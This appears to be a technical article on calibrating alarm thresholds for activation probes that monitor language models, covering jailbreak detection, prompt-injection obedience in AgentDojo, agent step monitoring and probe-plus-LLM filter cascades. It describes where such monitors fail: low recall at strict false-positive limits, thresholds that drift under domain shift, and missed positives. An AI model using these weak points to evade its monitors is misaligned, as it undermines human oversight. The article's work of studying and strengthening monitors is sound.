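AUROC summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal states, using four open-weight models and twelve families of jailbreak prompts. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA, a family of attacks that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. MTK caught 11% of these attacks when the threshold was set at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Every attack scored higher than about 92% of ordinary prompts, which is enough for a high AUROC, but most fell just short of the top 5%.

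In the same tests, a linear probe fitted on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the model. With a 5% limit on false alarms, its average recall was 40% to 71%. With a 1% limit, it was 19% to 42%, and no other internal detector exceeded 42%.

A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training it to rank well only where the FPR is below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10% FPR limit, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory and came from test data that had already been examined. A similar attempt for a 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%.

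### How many negatives a threshold needs

Suppose a developer wants an FPR of at most α. Let c be the score that a share α of all negatives exceed. Any threshold at or above c meets the limit, but the developer doesn't know c. The developer therefore scores m negatives that played no part in fitting the probe, and sets the threshold at the highest of these scores, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. This threshold is too low only if all m negatives scored below c. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if they are independent,

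P(FPR > α) = (1 − α)^m

To keep this probability at or below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the minimum grows roughly in inverse proportion to the limit:

| Limit on the FPR | Negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a general version for lower thresholds. (They print 45 for the 10% limit, but that is the number for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.) If the threshold is the r-th highest of the m scores, it is too low only when fewer than r of the negatives score above c. The probability of this is at most

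Σ (m choose j) αʲ (1 − α)^(m−j), with j running from 0 to r − 1

The developer uses the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ. With 1,750 held-out negatives and a 1% limit, r is 11, so ten negatives (0.57%) may score above the threshold. The gap between 0.57% and 1% allows for chance.

Without such a margin, the true false positive rate exceeds the target about half the time. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 negatives each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the negatives exceeded. The true false positive rate was below 5% in only about half of the data sets. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

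The minimum of 59 negatives is enough for the guarantee, but using so few lowers recall. A threshold at the highest of the 59 scores usually has a true FPR of just over 1%, far below the 5% limit. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example with five examples per class, recall is then about 45%. With 1,000 negatives, the threshold can be the 39th highest score, the true FPR is usually near 4%, and recall rises to about 65%. A threshold with a true FPR of exactly 5% would give 69% recall.

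The derivation doesn't use positives. A probe with random weights would get the same guarantee, yet it would typically flag about the same share of positives as of negatives. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which studies classifiers that may decline to classify an example, applies the same minimum sample size to each class separately. Guaranteeing 95% recall with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 held-out positives. With five, even a perfect test result supports a guarantee of only 55% recall at the same confidence, and adding negatives would not raise that figure.

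### What can break the guarantee

The negatives used to set the threshold must be separate from those used to fit the probe. In the 4,096-dimensional example with five examples per class, new negatives score so much higher than the training negatives that a threshold at the highest score among the training negatives would flag practically every new conversation. Choosing the layer using the threshold negatives also makes the threshold too low, but by less. Tong and colleagues reserve half of the negatives for the threshold. For a mean-difference probe with five positives and 1,750 negatives, reserving half raises the variance of the noise in the probe's direction by only 0.3%.

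The negatives must also be independent. Ten paraphrases of one question, or ten turns from one conversation, provide much less evidence than ten separate conversations. One test set in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* contained 2,237 scored steps by a browser agent, but these came from only 28 independent task templates with harmless runs.

Finally, the negatives must come from the same distribution as the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users. The linear probe's FPR, nominally 5%, rose to between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the collection of user prompts. Chance alone would rarely take it above 9%. The rise was partly because some of the probe's harmless training data also came from Dolly. The researchers removed duplicates, but Dolly prompts still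 scored lower than those from real users.

Setting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought the false positive rate back close to 5%, but it also cut the linear probe's average recall from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Recall had been higher only because the probe was raising far more false alarms than intended.

A guardrail that raises no false alarms on the data used to set its threshold can still raise many after such a change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts instead of reading activations. For each of two models, it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies during calibration. If those replies had been independent and typical of later ones, the true FPR would have been below 1.6% with 95% confidence. When the task templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model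 and 35.9% from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also reduced the number of unsafe cases caught from 11 of 19 to one.

A developer who refits the probe must also set a new threshold, and even then recall can change a great deal. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's stored prompts and reset the threshold each time, recall for SAA attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

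### Moving a threshold to another domain

A threshold can fail in a new domain even if the probe still ranks cases well there. In the compliance audit, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains and applied both to each of the others, for 380 ordered pairs. AUROC barely fell, but a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate in one domain gave a rate of 7% in the median pair and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile.

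AUROC can stay the same while a threshold's false positive rate changes, because AUROC compares cases only within the new domain. If every score there is one standard deviation higher, the ranking stays the same, but a 5% false positive rate becomes 26%. The audit fitted each direction on a domain's whole training set, and fitting on only ten pairs would add further variation.

The problem is worse for text unrelated to the training domain. The audit's probe flagged 18% of ordinary instructions from two general datasets and 44% of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. An operator who monitors all traffic would see both kinds of text.

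Resetting the threshold is much easier than refitting the probe because it requires no positives. A developer can take 299 ordinary conversations from the new domain and set a threshold for a 1% FPR. If misbehaviour is rare, most of the traffic can serve as negatives without labels. A positive hidden in the sample can only raise the threshold, so it doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it may set the threshold at the score of a case the probe should catch. If one conversation in 10,000 is positive, a sample of 3,000 has about a 26% chance of containing a positive. The developer should therefore read the highest-scoring conversations before fixing the threshold.

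### Ten checks of one task

A monitor for an AI agent may score every step of a task, and each step is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless task gets n independent checks, each with an FPR of p, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a false positive rate (FPR) p of 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. If the checks are not independent, the chance for n checks can be as low as p, when they all raise false alarms on the same tasks, or as high as np (up to 100%), when no two do. An operator therefore can't work out from the FPR for single steps how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

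One remedy is to set a stricter limit for each check. Keeping the rate at 5% per task over ten independent checks requires about 0.5% per check, which takes 585 independent negatives to guarantee. A better remedy is to take the highest score from each harmless task and apply the bound to those scores. The developer then needs 59 tasks, which contain about as many checks in total, but the checks within a task no longer have to be independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly uses one fixed threshold for every step and calibrates it to control the risk for the whole sequence. The guarantee still depends on the calibration tasks resembling those in use, including in length, since a longer task has more chances to produce a high score.

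### The alarm-policy audit

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applied these rules to four monitoring problems. It set each threshold with the order-statistic bound at 95% confidence, fixed it before the test, and counted alarms per conversation or task instead of per row of data. These are the results for probes that used activations alone:

| What the probe predicts | Calibration negatives | AUROC | Actual FPR and recall, 5% limit | Actual FPR and recall, 10% limit |
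|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| The agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| The browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The high-stakes probe's FPR stayed well below both limits, but the probe missed many positives. With 69 negatives, the 5% limit allowed only the highest score as the threshold, and the actual FPR was a fifth of that limit. Combining the activations with features of the text raised recall to 64% and 74%. The refusal probe had more negatives and came closer to the 10% limit. Some of its test requests also appeared in the training data, but its recall was nearly the same on the 762 that did not, at 71% and 77%.

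The third problem used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in the output of a tool that the agent uses. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the monitor, and as caught if any harmful attempt did. Despite an AUROC of 0.922, a second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 positive cases at the locked 5% threshold and four at 10%. The AUROC and recall are not fully comparable, because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts and recall over whole cases.

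AgentDojo also showed that false alarms can exceed the chosen limit when the calibration tasks don't represent the test tasks. Only the users' tasks were new, while the environment, the agent and the type of attack stayed the same. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the activation probe in the table raised them on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. A text monitor and one that combined text with activations both reached 20.0%. If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of doing this badly.

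The FPR can be high in one part of the traffic even when the overall rate is within the limit. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor's overall FPR was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat app, where the rate was 14.3%.

The browser agent had only 23 calibration negatives, too few for either FPR limit. At 95% confidence, the 10% limit requires 29 negatives and the 5% limit requires 59, while 23 can support a limit no lower than about 12%. The monitor therefore abstained, setting no threshold and raising no alarms. The audit rightly does not count this as a zero FPR.

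None of the four monitors reached the audit's target of 80% recall at both limits. That target was the project's own choice, and the 38 positive cases were just short of the 40 that the AgentDojo plan required. These were also not few-shot probes. The AgentDojo probe learned from 345 cases with up to ten attempts each. A few-shot probe would have the same threshold problems, and its direction would be noisier.

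### A few-shot probe as a first filter

A probe that isn't accurate enough to trigger an alarm may still be useful for deciding which conversations get a check that uses more computation, because a false alarm then only wastes some computation. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their best probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate is too low for a standalone monitor whose errors affect users, but their probes caught many more positives at false positive rates of 20% to 40%.

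How much a looser threshold helps depends on the quality of the probe. This is the recall in the Gaussian example with five examples per class:

| Share of negatives sent on | Recall, 100 dimensions | Recall, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 3% |
| 5% | 69% | 11% |
| 10% | 80% | 19% |
| 20% | 90% | 33% |

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 100 are positive. The 100-dimensional probe, used alone at a 1% false positive rate, would catch 43 positives and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Used as a filter that passes 10% of negatives, the probe would send 80 positives and about 100,000 negatives to the second check. If that check catches 90% of those positives and wrongly flags 0.1% of those negatives, the system catches 72 positives with about 100 false alarms. A better second check could not recover the 20 positives that the probe filters out.

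The whole system's recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the second check's recall on the cases it receives. To catch 90% overall with a second check that catches 95%, the filter must also catch about 95%. Using the probe as a filter makes false alarms matter less, but the developer still depends on its recall, which can't be established from a few positives. With plenty of labels, a recall target can hold. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used a series of probes to stop agents' runs early and assigned each stage a share of the permitted misses. Its average recall stayed within 0.024 of the target in all 24 configurations.

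Filters built on large training sets work well. Kramár and colleagues use one that clears prompts scoring below a lower threshold, flags those scoring above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. A developer with a few-shot probe should probably leave out the upper threshold, so that the language model checks every prompt the probe would otherwise flag on its own.

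The rule for choosing which cases to send on also has to suit the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the median score to a language model, and often matched its performance with a half to a third of the compute. Half of their test cases were positive, so the median lay between the two classes. When one conversation in 10,000 is positive, the median conversation is ordinary, and the system should send on the highest-scoring conversations instead.

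An operator can look for the filter's misses by also sending a random sample of low-scoring conversations to the second check. In the example with a million conversations a day, checking 1% of those below the threshold would add about 9,000 checks a day and find one missed positive every five or six days. These cases would be especially useful for the next version because the current probe did not recognise them. Until there are enough of them to measure recall, it is safer to use the probe to add conversations to an existing review than to exempt low-scoring ones from it.
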